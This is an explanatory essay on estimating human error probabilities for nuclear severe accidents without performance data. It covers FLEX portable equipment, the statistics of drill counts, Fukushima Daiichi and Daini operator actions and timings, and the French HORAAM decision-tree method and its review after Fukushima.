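# Estimating Human Error in Severe Accidents and Beyond-Design-Basis Events Without Performance Data

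## Why there are almost no error data for severe accidents

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that identifies what people might fail to do, or do wrongly, and estimates how likely each failure is. Each estimate is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined action in a defined situation. Nuclear engineers put HEPs into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment and human failures into accident frequencies. Outside the United States, this kind of model is usually called a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Analysts can estimate HEPs for routine work, such as testing and maintenance, from plant records, but almost no records exist for the actions crews would have to take in the worst accidents.

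*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of connecting a portable generator after a flood. Floodwater has cut a plant off from the grid and knocked out both of its emergency diesel generators. The operators should declare an extended loss of AC power (ELAP) within an hour, and the plant can cope for about four hours without a new source of power. Workers have to tow a 480-volt generator on a trailer from a storage building outside the plant fence, past debris, then lay the cables and connect it. It is dark and cold, parts of the route may be under one to three feet of water, and a connecting piece may be missing. Nobody is on hand to check the work, and the crew last trained for it two or three years ago.

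The generator is part of FLEX, the strategies the US industry adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident to keep nuclear fuel cool with portable pumps, generators and other equipment. The ELAP declaration starts the full FLEX response. FLEX addresses beyond-design-basis events, which are more severe than those engineers designed the plant to withstand. The idea of improvising with portable equipment predates Fukushima. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998), an international review of HRA practice, describes a German category of emergency actions for such events and gives the example of feeding a steam generator from a mobile fire pump after every installed system has failed.

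A PRA must include a probability that the crew fails to connect the generator, because the calculated risk scales with it. If, to use invented numbers, a flood removes all AC power once in 10,000 years and the core melts whenever the crew fails, then an HEP of 0.01 gives one melted core per million years from this cause. An HEP of 0.5 gives one per 20,000 years. Leaving the action out of the model amounts to assigning an HEP of 1, yet this was the usual practice as late as 2018. Analysts using SPAR-H, the NRC's simplified HRA method, treated hauling and connecting portable equipment as infeasible and gave it no credit, meaning that they did not let its possible success lower the calculated risk. Plant owners had bought the equipment and wanted the credit. The NRC uses its own PRA model of every operating reactor to review licence changes and judge the seriousness of events, so it needed a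 way to decide how much credit to give.

### Where error data usually come from

To estimate an HEP from experience, an analyst needs to know how many times people attempted the task, how many times they made the error, and under what circumstances. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers which human actions in a PRA have such data. Maintenance and testing happen all the time, so plants can count miscalibrated instruments and valves left in the wrong position, and the resulting estimates are fairly reliable. Errors that set off an accident are already included in the statistics on how often accidents begin. Data on what operators do after an accident has begun are rare because the accidents themselves are rare.

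Core damage is the extreme case. The well-known accidents at power stations, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, differ in reactor design, in cause and in what the crews had to do. Each teaches a great deal about how people fail. But an error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of attempts, and most of the actions of interest have been attempted only a handful of times, once or never. Analysts can't easily solve this by pooling data, because human performance depends so heavily on context that data from different plants, or from different scenarios at one plant, are hard to combine. Data from other industries are even harder to use.

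Simulators help a good deal to fill the gap in data on control-room work before core damage, because crews can use them to rehearse accidents that never happen. Électricité de France, the French utility, compared real cases of a spurious start of the emergency cooling injection with simulator runs of the same event. According to preliminary results reported by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, operators' errors in the simulator were realistic, and so were the times they took for actions that did not depend on people outside the control room. Diagnosis seemed less realistic. Operators in a simulator know that their mistakes have no consequences, usually work in the daytime, and do not have to deal with colleagues elsewhere in the plant who interrupt them or fail to report back. The researchers could find no general correction for these differences, which ran in both directions, and French analysts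 used the simulator data uncorrected.

That is decent support for using simulators to study familiar events that crews handle by following a procedure. It offers little support for using them to study the portable generator job, most of which takes place outdoors and depends on people whom a control-room simulator leaves out. Nobody can repeat the French comparison for a melted core, because there are too few real cases to compare with.

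The remaining possible source of data is drills with the equipment itself. American plants had validated their FLEX strategies by 2018, but Xing and colleagues caution that they did so with a freshly trained "A team", and that a crew that has not touched the equipment for several years may do worse. Refresher training took place only every few years and did not always include hands-on practice. No one collected the results systematically, so there is no count of crew failures from which to estimate an HEP.

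### What changes after core damage

The crew connects the generator to try to save the core. If that fails, they may face a severe accident, one that badly damages the reactor core, and the actions that follow are even less like anything in the records. A Level 1 PRA follows events up to core damage, and a Level 2 PRA follows them from core damage to the release of radioactive material into the environment. Connecting the generator is a Level 1 action. Venting the containment, the building around the reactor, after the core has melted is a Level 2 action. The crew deliberately releases gas, and perhaps some radioactive material, so that the pressure does not break the building open.

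Nearly all HRA methods were developed for Level 1, particularly for control-room operators with working instruments and good instructions. *Applicability of Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Severe Accidents* (Boring, St. Germain and colleagues, 2015) summarises an earlier comparison, by Susan Cooper and two colleagues at the NRC, of how Level 2 differs from those conditions. Before core damage, crews follow emergency operating procedures (EOPs), which are detailed and which they train on. Afterwards they turn to severe accident management guidelines (SAMGs), which are less detailed and leave much more to judgement. This difference affects data collection as well as performance. An observer can check a crew against a procedure step by step and mark the steps it missed, but it is much less clear what should count as an error when a guideline asks people to weigh several options.

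Different people also make the decisions. The control room makes most Level 1 decisions, but after core damage responsibility shifts to the technical support center, the plant's on-site emergency team, with advice and sometimes help from outside organisations. Data on control-room crews' performance therefore describe the wrong group. The support center also has less information, because instruments may have failed or may give false readings, and staff may be unable to check in person. Some course of action can generally save the core before it is damaged, but afterwards every option may do harm, as venting does.

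Carrying out a decision is also harder. Radiation, heat or smoke may make work outside the control room dangerous or impossible. The job may need extra people and special equipment from off site, which may not arrive if an earthquake or flood has struck the whole region.

These conditions allow errors of commission, in which operators do something that makes matters worse. Level 1 analysis has mostly set these errors aside, and a typical HRA looks for errors of omission, in which operators do not take a step that the procedure calls for. Operators at Three Mile Island committed an error of commission when they switched off pumps that would otherwise have controlled the loss of cooling water, and the core was badly damaged. Boring and colleagues expect such errors to play a larger part after core damage, when people have to rely on their own understanding of the plant, but they found no research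 on them at Level 2. An analyst can list the steps of a procedure and estimate how likely a crew is to miss each one, but there is no comparable list of the wrong things a worried and badly informed emergency team might decide to do.

It is hard to know how much to adjust a Level 1 error rate for the conditions of a severe accident. Most methods work roughly by starting from a basic HEP and adjusting it for performance-influencing factors, which are conditions, such as training, stress or darkness, that change the chance of failure. Boring and colleagues write that how much Level 2 conditions change error rates is not fully understood, and that analysts have to borrow the values they use at Level 1 until someone does the research. They think this probably means using THERP, the oldest and most widely used method, in situations for which its lookup tables were not intended. St. Germain, Boring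 and colleagues, in *Modification of the SPAR-H Method to Support HRA for Level 2 PSA*, say the same of current methods in general, including SPAR-H.

Demand for numbers has meanwhile grown. In *Can we quantify human reliability in Level 2 PSA?*, Raganelli and Kirwan report that regulators now require Level 2 studies and have given them greater priority since Fukushima. As their title suggests, they consider it an open question whether analysts can quantify human reliability in these studies.

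### How many drills it would take

A simple calculation illustrates how much data the plants would need. Suppose crews carry out n independent drills and never fail. If the true HEP is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the HEP is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. For reasonably large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ten drills without a failure therefore show only that the HEP is probably below about 0.3. Showing that it is below 0.01 takes about 300 drills without a failure.

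If sixty sites each held one scored drill every three years, there would be twenty drills a year, and 300 drills would take 15 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 475 drills, or nearly 24 years. The method is unworkable for smaller probabilities. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency mentions British studies with HEPs as low as 1 in 100,000 for failing to trip the reactor by hand. By the same rule, demonstrating that figure directly would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

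Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats all the drills as repetitions of one task, when FLEX arrangements differ greatly from plant to plant. A drill on a dry afternoon also provides data only for those conditions, but the PRA must include an HEP for a flood at night. Bounding the HEP separately for each of the eight combinations of light or dark, warm or cold, and recent or stale training would take 2,400 drills over 120 years.

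However, the calculation is this discouraging only if crews are very reliable. If they failed one drill in ten, five years at the same pace would produce about ten failures in a hundred attempts, enough for a useful estimate of the HEP, roughly between 0.05 and 0.18. So FLEX data were missing in 2018 partly because accidents are rare and partly because no one had set up a way to count attempts and failures.

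### What analysts have used instead

Analysts need numbers for the PRA now, so they have looked for evidence that resembles the missing data in some respect. The most similar kind of evidence comes from a real accident. At Fukushima Daiichi, people attempted many of the relevant actions under severe accident conditions, but it is only one accident at one site.

Crisis exercises can be repeated and involve the right people, but the teams know they are in no danger. French researchers built HORAAM from observations of emergency teams in such exercises. Boring and colleagues describe it as the only HRA method designed specifically for Level 2.

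Other analysts start from tasks that people perform often enough for errors to be counted. Connecting a cable during routine maintenance is physically similar to connecting one after a flood, and German plants have supplied error rates for this kind of work. Broader collections of error data add simulator training records, laboratory experiments, and figures from aviation, railways and offshore oil. Xing and colleagues gathered both kinds of data. Such data are attractive because the number of attempts is known, but analysts still have to judge how much a flood would increase the error rate.

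That decision usually falls to experts, who sometimes supply the whole number. Even well before Fukushima, most of the error probabilities in the Level 2 study for the Dutch plant at Borssele came from expert opinion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Boring and colleagues raise an objection from Raganelli and Kirwan, that almost nobody is qualified to estimate how often people fail in such rare accidents. An engineer who has spent a career around portable pumps may still have no idea whether the HEP in a flood is 0.05 or 0.5.

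An analyst can also model the accident and the crew's tasks together on a computer, run the model as many times as needed and count how often the crew finishes before the core is damaged. However, the task times and the rules for the crew's behaviour have to come from another source, and if a task time is wrong, more runs will not reveal the error.

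## Fukushima Daiichi as a source of data on operator actions

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the backup diesel generators, switchboards and batteries. Units 1, 2 and 3 had been running when the earthquake struck. Their crews spent the next four days trying to cool them with whatever equipment they could find, often in darkness and rising radiation, and fuel melted in all three reactors. The actions they attempted included venting a containment, pumping in water from a fire engine and connecting a portable generator.

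Two detailed chronologies give times for these actions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US industry body, published *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* in 2011, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, published *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* in 2012. TEPCO supplied most of the information for the INPO report and reviewed it for accuracy, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. TEPCO's investigators interviewed about 600 people and compared their accounts with plant records, but the company had an obvious interest in presenting its decisions favorably.

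*Experience feedback from Fukushima towards Human Reliability Analysis* (Fauchille, Bonneville and Maguer, 2014), a conference paper from IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, also gives some durations. Fauchille et al. relied on public information available in 2012 and warn that they may have misunderstood some of it. For instance, their list of hydrogen explosions includes Unit 2 and omits Unit 3, while INPO places the explosions at Units 1, 3 and 4.

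### What the crews tried to do

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which can cool a reactor for hours without a pump. Each takes steam from the reactor, condenses it in pipes that run through a tank of water, and lets the condensed water flow back to the reactor. Both started automatically after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, so the operators shut them off, as their procedure required, and then switched one on and off to control the pressure. That condenser happened to be off when the tsunami cut the power at about 15:37. The indicator lamps went dark, so the operators could no longer tell which valves were open.

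Operators going to check the condenser turned back at 17:50 because radiation at the entrance to the reactor building was above normal. At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed two valves closed. The operators opened both and saw steam, which soon stopped, and at 18:25 they closed one valve again. INPO could give no reason for closing it. TEPCO later explained that the operators thought other valves, inside the containment, had shut, and feared that the condenser's tank had lost its water. The operators reopened the valve at 21:30. An inspection months later found the tank still 65% full, so the condenser may have done little cooling.

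It is unclear whether leaving the valve open at 18:25 could have saved the core. INPO cites calculations that fuel damage might have begun four and a half hours after the earthquake, at about 19:15. Fauchille and colleagues put the start of melting about two hours after the tsunami, or roughly 17:35. When the lamps came on, the operators therefore had about an hour left by the first estimate but were already forty minutes too late by the second.

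Dead instruments caused much of this confusion, and the site superintendent gave priority to restoring them. Workers carried batteries and cables into the control room, checked the wiring against drawings and obtained a water-level reading for Unit 1 at 21:19. The restored gauge wrongly showed the water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, and within an hour and a quarter it showed 59 centimetres, although no pump was supplying water. Calculations cited by INPO indicate that the core may by then have been uncovered for more than three hours. TEPCO later confirmed that water in the gauge's reference pipe may have boiled, which makes the level look higher than it is.

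At 17:12 the superintendent had also ordered staff to look into injecting water with fire engines. The tsunami had wrecked one of the plant's three engines, and road damage and debris had trapped another near Units 5 and 6. A displaced oil tank and a security gate without power blocked the third engine's routes to Unit 1 until workers broke the lock on another gate. In the early morning a search party failed to find the hose connection on the turbine building because an open door hid it. A second party found it, and the first water went in at about 04:00, but rising radiation then interrupted the work until 05:46. For the first few hours the engine made repeated trips between a tank and the building, delivering on average less than 10 gallons a minute. Fauchille and colleagues think the water probably came too late to prevent failure of the reactor vessel.

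High pressure in the containment also limited the flow. Workers discovered this only at 23:50 on the first night, when they connected a gauge to the small generator that ran the control-room lights. It read 600 kilopascals, above the maximum operating pressure of 528. Sixteen minutes later, the superintendent ordered preparations for venting. No procedure explained how to open the vent valves without power, so the operators worked one out from drawings. The government agreed to venting at 01:30, but TEPCO waited for a press conference and then for confirmation that nearby residents had left. The operators received the order to vent at 09:04.

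Two operators opened the first valve by hand. The next pair could not reach the second valve because of radiation, and one of them received 106 millisieverts, above the emergency limit of 100. The crew tried to open it from the control room using temporary batteries and the compressed air left in the pipes, then fetched a small compressor from a subcontractor's office. The vent opened at 14:30. Pressure dropped and the flow of water rose to about 50 gallons a minute, but the core had been overheating since the previous evening. Hydrogen exploded in the reactor building at 15:36.

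Unit 3 had kept some battery power, and steam-driven pumps cooled it until 02:42 on 13 March, when its high-pressure injection system stopped. INPO reports that the system "tripped", whereas Fauchille and colleagues describe a manual stop. The crew could not restart it because the batteries were exhausted. They turned to a diesel fire pump, but first they had to lower the reactor's pressure by releasing steam, and they had no power to open a relief valve. The pressure rose from about 0.6 to more than 7 megapascals. Workers collected batteries from cars, opened a relief valve at around 09:00 and started injecting water at 09:25, about five hours after the core had begun to uncover. Fauchille and colleagues note that the on-site emergency team heard late about the stop, and suggest that it might otherwise have acted to prevent the core from melting.

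The nearest equivalent to the FLEX generator job took place at Unit 2. Generator trucks began arriving at about 22:00 on the first evening. Because the flood had ruined most of the switchgear, forty workers had to lay 200 metres of cable, weighing more than a ton, through debris and past open manholes to a usable panel. They finished at 15:30 the next day, but six minutes later the explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable and the truck before the crew had started any pumps.

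### Why the accident gives no error rate

An analyst who wants an error rate from these events has to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a failure. For example, crews eventually vented Units 1 and 3 but never managed to vent Unit 2, which gives one failure in three. But pressure exceeded the containment's design limit at all three reactors, so if success means venting before that point, crews failed all three times. At Unit 3, a vent valve closed again when its air bottle leaked, and workers had to replace the bottle and reopen the valve, so counting each reopening as an attempt would change the total again.

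The generator cable raises a similar problem. The forty workers completed their assigned job, so an analyst studying cable-laying would record a success, but a PRA analyst wants to know whether the crew supplied power before the core was damaged. They did not, partly because of an explosion at another reactor.

That explosion also shows why the three reactors were not three independent trials. One superintendent and one emergency centre were responsible for all of them, and their crews competed for the same equipment. When Unit 3 lost its first cooling pump on 12 March, its operators asked for a fire engine, but every available engine was at Unit 1. The explosion at Unit 3 two days later shut a vent valve at Unit 2 and damaged its hoses. Some of the influence was helpful. After the trouble at Unit 1, the operators planned to open the vent valves at Units 2 and 3 early, while radiation there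 was still low. HRA analysts call this kind of link dependence, meaning that failing at one action makes failing at the next more likely. At Fukushima Daiichi it existed between reactors as well as between the steps of one job.

Many of these actions also had no procedure against which an analyst could count errors. According to a review by NRC staff, *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), the plant's accident procedures assumed that only one reactor would be in trouble, that AC power would be available or soon return, and that batteries and communications would work. An analyst would need another standard to judge the venting plan that the Unit 1 crew devised.

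People also disagree about which late actions were errors. INPO writes that the decision to complete the evacuation before venting Unit 1 delayed water injection, and that the plant's guidelines did not specifically require the wait. Siu and colleagues list the same delay as an example of successful teamwork. Both views are reasonable, because the wait protected residents from a planned release but left the reactor with little water. An analyst estimating an HEP for "operators fail to vent in time" would have to count the delay as a failure, even though the operators were following a decision made above them.

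The stop at Unit 3 is ambiguous in another way. If the injection system tripped by itself, the PRA should treat the stop as an equipment failure, and the crew's HEP covers only what they did next. If the operators stopped it by hand, the stop may be an error of commission, depending on what they could have known about the batteries and the relief valves.

### What Fukushima Daini adds

Crews at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other nuclear plant on the same coast, also had to restore cooling after the tsunami. They succeeded, and all four reactors reached cold shutdown without core damage. Leaving these crews out would bias any estimate of human error, since investigators study plants that melt down much more than plants that do not.

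If each reactor counts as one attempt to keep a core cool, Fukushima Daiichi gives three failures in three attempts. Adding the four reactors at Daini gives three failures in seven, or 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.82. That interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if the reactors were independent. Counting each site as a single attempt gives one failure in two, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.99.

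Analysts also have no obvious place to stop adding cases. Units 5 and 6 at Daiichi reached cold shutdown too, but they had been shut down for months before the earthquake and needed much less cooling. At Onagawa, a plant further north, the earthquake cut several power lines and complicated the shutdown, and the tsunami caused flooding. An analyst could defend including or excluding each of these.

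Daini shows that crews can restore cooling after a severe earthquake and tsunami, so an HEP of 1 for every improvised action after such an event would be too pessimistic. But it doesn't provide an HEP for the conditions at Units 1 and 2 of Daiichi, because the tsunami was lower at Daini and the plant kept one line to the grid. Surviving equipment also made a difference within Daiichi, where one air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived and crews ran temporary cables from it to Unit 5. These cases suggest that surviving power matters a great deal, but with so few of them, it is hard to separate its effect from those of flood damage, reactor type and the people in charge.

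### The problem of hindsight

French and American risk analysts reviewed the accident for lessons they could apply to HRA. Fauchille and colleagues compared it with the factors in HORAAM, the French model built from crisis exercises. Siu and colleagues sorted the difficulties into those that existing methods could probably handle and those that needed new methods. Analysts could also assign a probability to each action after the event, but that number would be difficult to interpret.

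An analyst who set out in 2012 to calculate the HEP for keeping Unit 1's isolation condenser running would have to rate the available time, the quality of the information and the stress on the crew. Knowing that the core melted, the gauges were wrong and the condenser did not run, the analyst would naturally choose the worst rating for each. The HEP would come out close to 1, and the crew did fail, but this would hardly test the method because the outcome influenced the inputs. A fair test would use only what someone could have known before the tsunami, or ratings from analysts who did not know the outcome. Using only prior knowledge would probably leave out important conditions, such as the radiation from debris scattered by the explosions, which Siu and colleagues doubt anyone would have anticipated. Finding analysts who do not know the outcome is scarcely practical for such a famous accident.

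Even a fair test would reveal little, because each action happened only once. Suppose one method gives an HEP of 0.3 for an action, another gives 0.9, and the crew fails. The failure is three times as likely under the second method, so it triples the odds in that method's favour. This is weak evidence for choosing between the two values, and the choice would change the calculated risk by a factor of three.

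Hindsight also affects the evidence about what people were thinking. TEPCO's investigators interviewed staff after the accident, so anyone who explained why the operators closed the condenser valve at 18:25 already knew what had followed. TEPCO asked a committee of outside experts to check that its investigation had not taken a retrospective point of view. The explanation may well be right, but an analyst who uses it to rate how difficult the decision was should treat it as a recollection by people who had reason to wonder whether they had made a mistake.

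### What analysts can take from the accident

Durations are the most usable numbers and a necessary input to models of whether a crew finishes in time. The table gives clock times from INPO and TEPCO and the elapsed times calculated from them.

| Task | Start | Finish | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the Unit 1 water-level reading | Reading lost, 15:50, 11 March | 21:19, 11 March | 5 h 29 min |
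| Inject water into Unit 1 by fire engine | Order to look into it, 17:12, 11 March | First water, about 04:00, 12 March | About 10 h 50 min |
| Connect a generator truck at Unit 2 | First trucks arrive, about 22:00, 11 March | 15:30, 12 March | About 17 h 30 min |
| Vent Unit 1 | Order to vent, 09:04, 12 March | 14:30, 12 March | 5 h 26 min |
| Resume injection at Unit 1 after the explosion | 15:36, 12 March | 19:04, 12 March | 3 h 28 min |
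| Resume injection at Unit 3 after the high-pressure system stopped | 02:42, 13 March | 09:25, 13 March | 6 h 43 min |
| Resume injection at Unit 3 after the explosion | 11:01, 14 March | 16:30, 14 March | 5 h 29 min |

The durations that Fauchille and colleagues give agree only partly with these. Their figure of almost six hours for the interruption of injection at Unit 3 after the explosion is slightly high but close enough. Their four hours for the first venting of Unit 1 is too short if measured from the order to vent, but it roughly fits the time from the first attempt to open the second valve remotely, at 10:17. Measured from the order to prepare, at 00:06, the time is more than fourteen hours. Anyone using a venting time in a PRA therefore has to say which signal or order it is measured from, because the choice can change the result by a factor of more than three.

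The third figure is harder to reconcile. Fauchille and colleagues write that it took five hours to drive a fire engine to Unit 1 from near Unit 5, but according to both chronologies the engine parked there could not get through. The figure may have come from TEPCO's report that the road to Units 5 and 6 reopened at 22:15, about five hours after the superintendent's order. This is only a guess, and it would be unwise to use the five hours as a measured driving time.

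The accident also revealed failure modes that an analyst might not have thought of, such as equipment running out of fuel, which happened at least twice. Unit 1's diesel fire pump ran dry on the first night and would not start again after workers refilled it. At Unit 2, radiation prevented anyone from staying beside the fire engine. At 19:20 on 14 March, a worker on a periodic round found that it had run out of fuel, just when the reactor's pressure had dropped far enough for water to enter. Workers restarted it at 19:54. An HRA limited to whether the crew could connect the pump would miss this failure.

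The contractors who normally drove and operated the fire engines unexpectedly stopped because the radiation exceeded what their contract allowed, and TEPCO's own operators lacked the skill to inject water with the engines. Analysts who assume in a FLEX analysis that trained people will be available should at least check who employs them and whether they have agreed to work in those conditions.

The chronologies also record performance-influencing factors such as darkness, aftershocks, protective clothing, broken communications and shortages of food and rest. Field workers often had to walk back to the control room to report or to receive new instructions. One job gives a rough measure of the combined effect. Checking whether Unit 2's steam-driven cooling pump was running would normally take about ten minutes, but in the dark and through floodwater it took more than an hour, and the workers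 turned back without reaching the pump. They had heard faint metallic sounds and took them to mean that it was running.

An analyst can use a sixfold increase in time to estimate how long a similar job might take, but not to decide whether to multiply the HEP by two or by fifty. Siu and colleagues think that expert users of modern HRA methods could represent most of these conditions, at least at a high level, but that they lack guidance on how to do so and a technical basis for that guidance.

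## HORAAM, a French model built from crisis exercises

HORAAM (Human and Organizational Reliability Analysis in Accident Management) is a French HRA method for severe accidents. It predates Fukushima by about ten years, so French analysts could compare an existing model with the accident. *Quantifying human and organizational factors in accident management using decision trees* (Vogel, Baumont and colleagues, 2000) describes the method's development at IPSN, the predecessor of IRSN. In the 2000s IRSN used HORAAM in its first Level 2 PSA, which covered the 900-megawatt reactors of Électricité de France (EDF).

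French SAMGs call for two kinds of action, as Fritel, Kioseyian and colleagues (2024) explain in *IRSN Level 2 PSA for the French 1300 Mwe PWRs Series*. The control-room crew takes immediate actions without consulting anyone, because their benefit is clear if the crew is quick enough. One example is opening relief valves to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit. Delayed actions may do harm as well as good, so a crisis organisation, which includes a team at the plant and national teams elsewhere, has to weigh the risks before the crew acts.

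HORAAM therefore had to cover how these teams receive information and make decisions, as well as whether an operator opens the right valve. French Level 1 methods drew heavily on simulator sessions in which crews followed EOPs. According to Fauchille and colleagues, the developers could not reuse those data because the sessions left out the crisis teams' exchanges and decisions.

### Crisis exercises as evidence

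The developers observed France's regular nuclear crisis exercises at IRSN's crisis centre, at EDF's headquarters and at plants, covering several reactor series and accident scenarios. From these observations they drew up a list of "influence factors", HORAAM's name for performance-influencing factors. They then interviewed crisis experts, who confirmed the list and ranked the factors. The exercises provided no error rates, so the probabilities are based on judgements that the experts gave later.

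Exercises are a reasonable source for such a list. The teams work from several places with incomplete information, and an observer can see where messages are delayed or discussions take too long. But the scenario's writers choose which difficulties the teams will meet. Nobody can safely reproduce the radiation and debris of a real accident either, so an observer is likely to learn more about how teams decide to open a valve than about how hard it is to reach.

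Korean researchers have since used exercises in a similar way, to work out the structure of the task rather than to count failures. In *SAMG-based human reliability analysis method in support of Level 2 PSA*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) had participants work through imagined severe accidents in table-top exercises. The researchers looked for the steps where errors seemed likely, estimated roughly how long each guideline took, and compared the complexity of the judgements in pairs.

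### Seven factors and about a hundred branches

The table lists HORAAM's factors in the experts' order, starting with the most influential.

| Rank | Factor | What it covers | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time for decision | Obtaining, checking and processing information, then deciding | Short, medium, long |
| 2 | Information and measurement | Quality of the readings in the control room and the means of sending them to the crisis teams | Satisfactory, unsatisfactory |
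| 3 | Decision difficulty | How hard it is to make the right decision | Easy, medium, difficult |
| 4 | Difficulty for the operator | Procedures, experience and knowledge, leaving aside working conditions | Easy, difficult |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Radiation, heat, smoke, gas and cramped spaces | Normal, difficult |
| 6 | Scenario difficulty | The overall accident situation | Easy, difficult |
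| 7 | Involvement of the crisis organisation | Who is helping the crew | Nobody, local team, local and national teams |

These factors form a decision tree. The analyst starts with the time for decision, chooses its state and follows that branch to the next factor, continuing until the last branch ends in an HEP. A tree allows the effect of one factor to depend on the others. For example, failed gauges may matter little when the team has a day to send someone to look, but may be decisive when it has half an hour.

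The drawback is that trees grow quickly as factors are added. Seven factors with these states have 432 possible combinations, yet HORAAM has only about a hundred branches. This is partly because the seventh factor applies only when the time is medium or long, since the crisis teams need time to assemble. That still leaves 336 combinations, so the developers must have merged others. Fauchille and colleagues do not say which, but the likely candidates are those where the first few factors already determine the outcome.

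### How the developers filled in the probabilities

Even a hundred branches were too many for the developers to estimate each HEP by counting failures. Showing that one HEP is below 0.01 takes about 300 trials without a failure, so a hundred branches would take about 30,000.

The developers also rejected a common shortcut, in which each expert scores every factor's influence and the analyst converts the scores into probabilities. Separate scores cannot represent how one factor changes the effect of another.

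Instead, they considered the factors in threes and twos, beginning with triplets, which are combinations of three factors in particular states. Fauchille and colleagues do not list the triplets they used, but a plausible example is a long time, satisfactory information and an easy decision. Some triplets came up identically in most experts' answers. The developers set the HEP at 0.0001, the lowest value in the tree, if the experts thought a triplet would undoubtedly lead to success, and at 1 if they thought it would undoubtedly lead to failure. One triplet can set the HEP for many branches, because it applies whatever the states of the other four factors. The example above covers 24 of the 432 combinations.

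For the remaining branches, those in the middle, the developers used the experts' marks together with doublets, which are pairs of factors that the experts agreed were favourable or unfavourable. The marks therefore played a part, but only within limits that the triplets had already fixed. Fauchille and colleagues give neither the formula for combining doublets and marks nor any of the resulting HEPs.

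The choice of formula could matter a great deal. The midpoint between 0.0001 and 1 is 0.01 on a logarithmic scale but about 0.5 on a linear one. Neither midpoint comes from HORAAM, but they show that two analysts could agree that a situation is "in the middle" and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of fifty.

The value of 0.0001 is also open to doubt. Experts who say that a team will undoubtedly succeed might mean that it would fail once in a thousand attempts or once in a hundred thousand, and nobody has watched enough attempts to tell. If the developers had chosen 0.001, the calculated risk from failures on those branches would be ten times as high. The experts' agreement only modestly supports the lower number, since they may all have been thinking of the same exercises. The value of 1 is safer because it means treating failure as certain.

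The harm done by a wrong value depends on how it is used. IRSN (2013) explains in a European guide to Level 2 PSA that French rules set no numerical limit that a utility must prove it meets, and that IRSN uses its own studies to review EDF's conclusions. In such a review, an error that affected every HEP equally might do little damage, but one at one end of the tree could still change which accidents appear most important.

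### Following two paths

Suppose an analyst wants the HEP for venting a containment. In a favourable case, the pressure is rising slowly and the team has a long time to decide. The gauges work, the decision is easy, and the operators know their procedure well, which is a good one. The route to the valves is clear, the accident is otherwise simple, and both the local and national teams are helping. Every factor is in its best state, so the path contains any favourable triplet that the experts could reasonably have chosen, and the HEP should be 0.0001.

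In an unfavourable case, the team has little time and no reliable pressure reading. The decision is difficult because venting would release radioactive gas before residents have left. The operators have no procedure for opening the valves without power, radiation near the valves is high, and several systems have failed. The seventh factor does not apply because time is short. By the same reasoning, the HEP should be 1.

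Most real cases lie between these two. If the only change to the favourable case is high radiation at the valves, the HEP depends on how much weight the developers gave the fifth factor, and there is no published value.

The analyst also has to choose the states, and colleagues may disagree about them. *A French Experiment about CREAM* (Fauchille and Roisin, 2016) describes this problem in CREAM, a general-purpose HRA method that also relies on ratings of the situation. Analysts rating the same event chose different states because the definitions were too vague. For example, the definitions did not make clear how loud the alarms had to be before working conditions counted as bad. IRSN wrote a user's guide with rules for choosing. Fauchille and Roisin wondered whether most methods of this type share the weakness, and HORAAM's choice between "easy" and "difficult" looks just as open to disagreement.

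### The comparison with Fukushima

In 2012 IRSN compared HORAAM with the first few days at Fukushima Daiichi. Fauchille and colleagues listed the conditions that had made work difficult there and matched them to the model's seven factors. The French reactors have a different design, but the team judged the last-resort actions, injecting water and lowering the pressure, similar enough to compare.

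They kept the first four factors unchanged. On time, they noted that Unit 1's core began to degrade within a few hours, whereas Units 2 and 3 had about 70 and 40 hours. Even 70 hours was not enough, because the simplest jobs took so long under those conditions. They concluded that a "short" time means around ten hours in a degraded situation, compared with around one hour normally. A team with five hours might therefore be on the medium branch on an ordinary day and on the short branch after a tsunami. However, by definition the time factor covers only gathering information and deciding, and much of the delay at Fukushima came later, while crews carried out the decisions.

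The second factor also mattered, because the computer system that normally showed the same plant data to the control room, the on-site emergency team and TEPCO's headquarters lost power. People then had to pass readings on by telephone, which was slow, and some information never arrived. Decisions were difficult because the site superintendent was responsible both for limiting radioactive releases and for protecting his workers, and almost every job outside the control room put them in danger. The fourth factor separates familiar actions from rare ones. Injecting water with a fire engine was rare, and there was no procedure for connecting the hoses.

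The fifth factor, environmental conditions, had too little effect on the HEP in HORAAM. Fauchille and colleagues call radiation the first cause of failure for human actions at Fukushima, and they recommended reassessing the factor and increasing its influence. The developers' reliance on exercises may partly explain the problem, since experts whose experience came largely from exercises would have had little reason to give the environment more weight.

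Scenario difficulty was largely redundant as a factor. A total loss of power makes a scenario difficult, but the analyst has already counted its effects under poor information and difficult decisions. The experts had originally wanted a factor for multiple failures, but the quantification based on their interviews gave it little weight. Fauchille and colleagues recommended removing the factor.

The seventh factor was whether the crisis teams were present. HORAAM assumes that the French organisation is available four hours after the accident begins and that its influence stays constant after that. The HEP falls slightly when the local team is available and a little more when the national organisation is too. At Fukushima the emergency team was present but had to deal with several damaged reactors.

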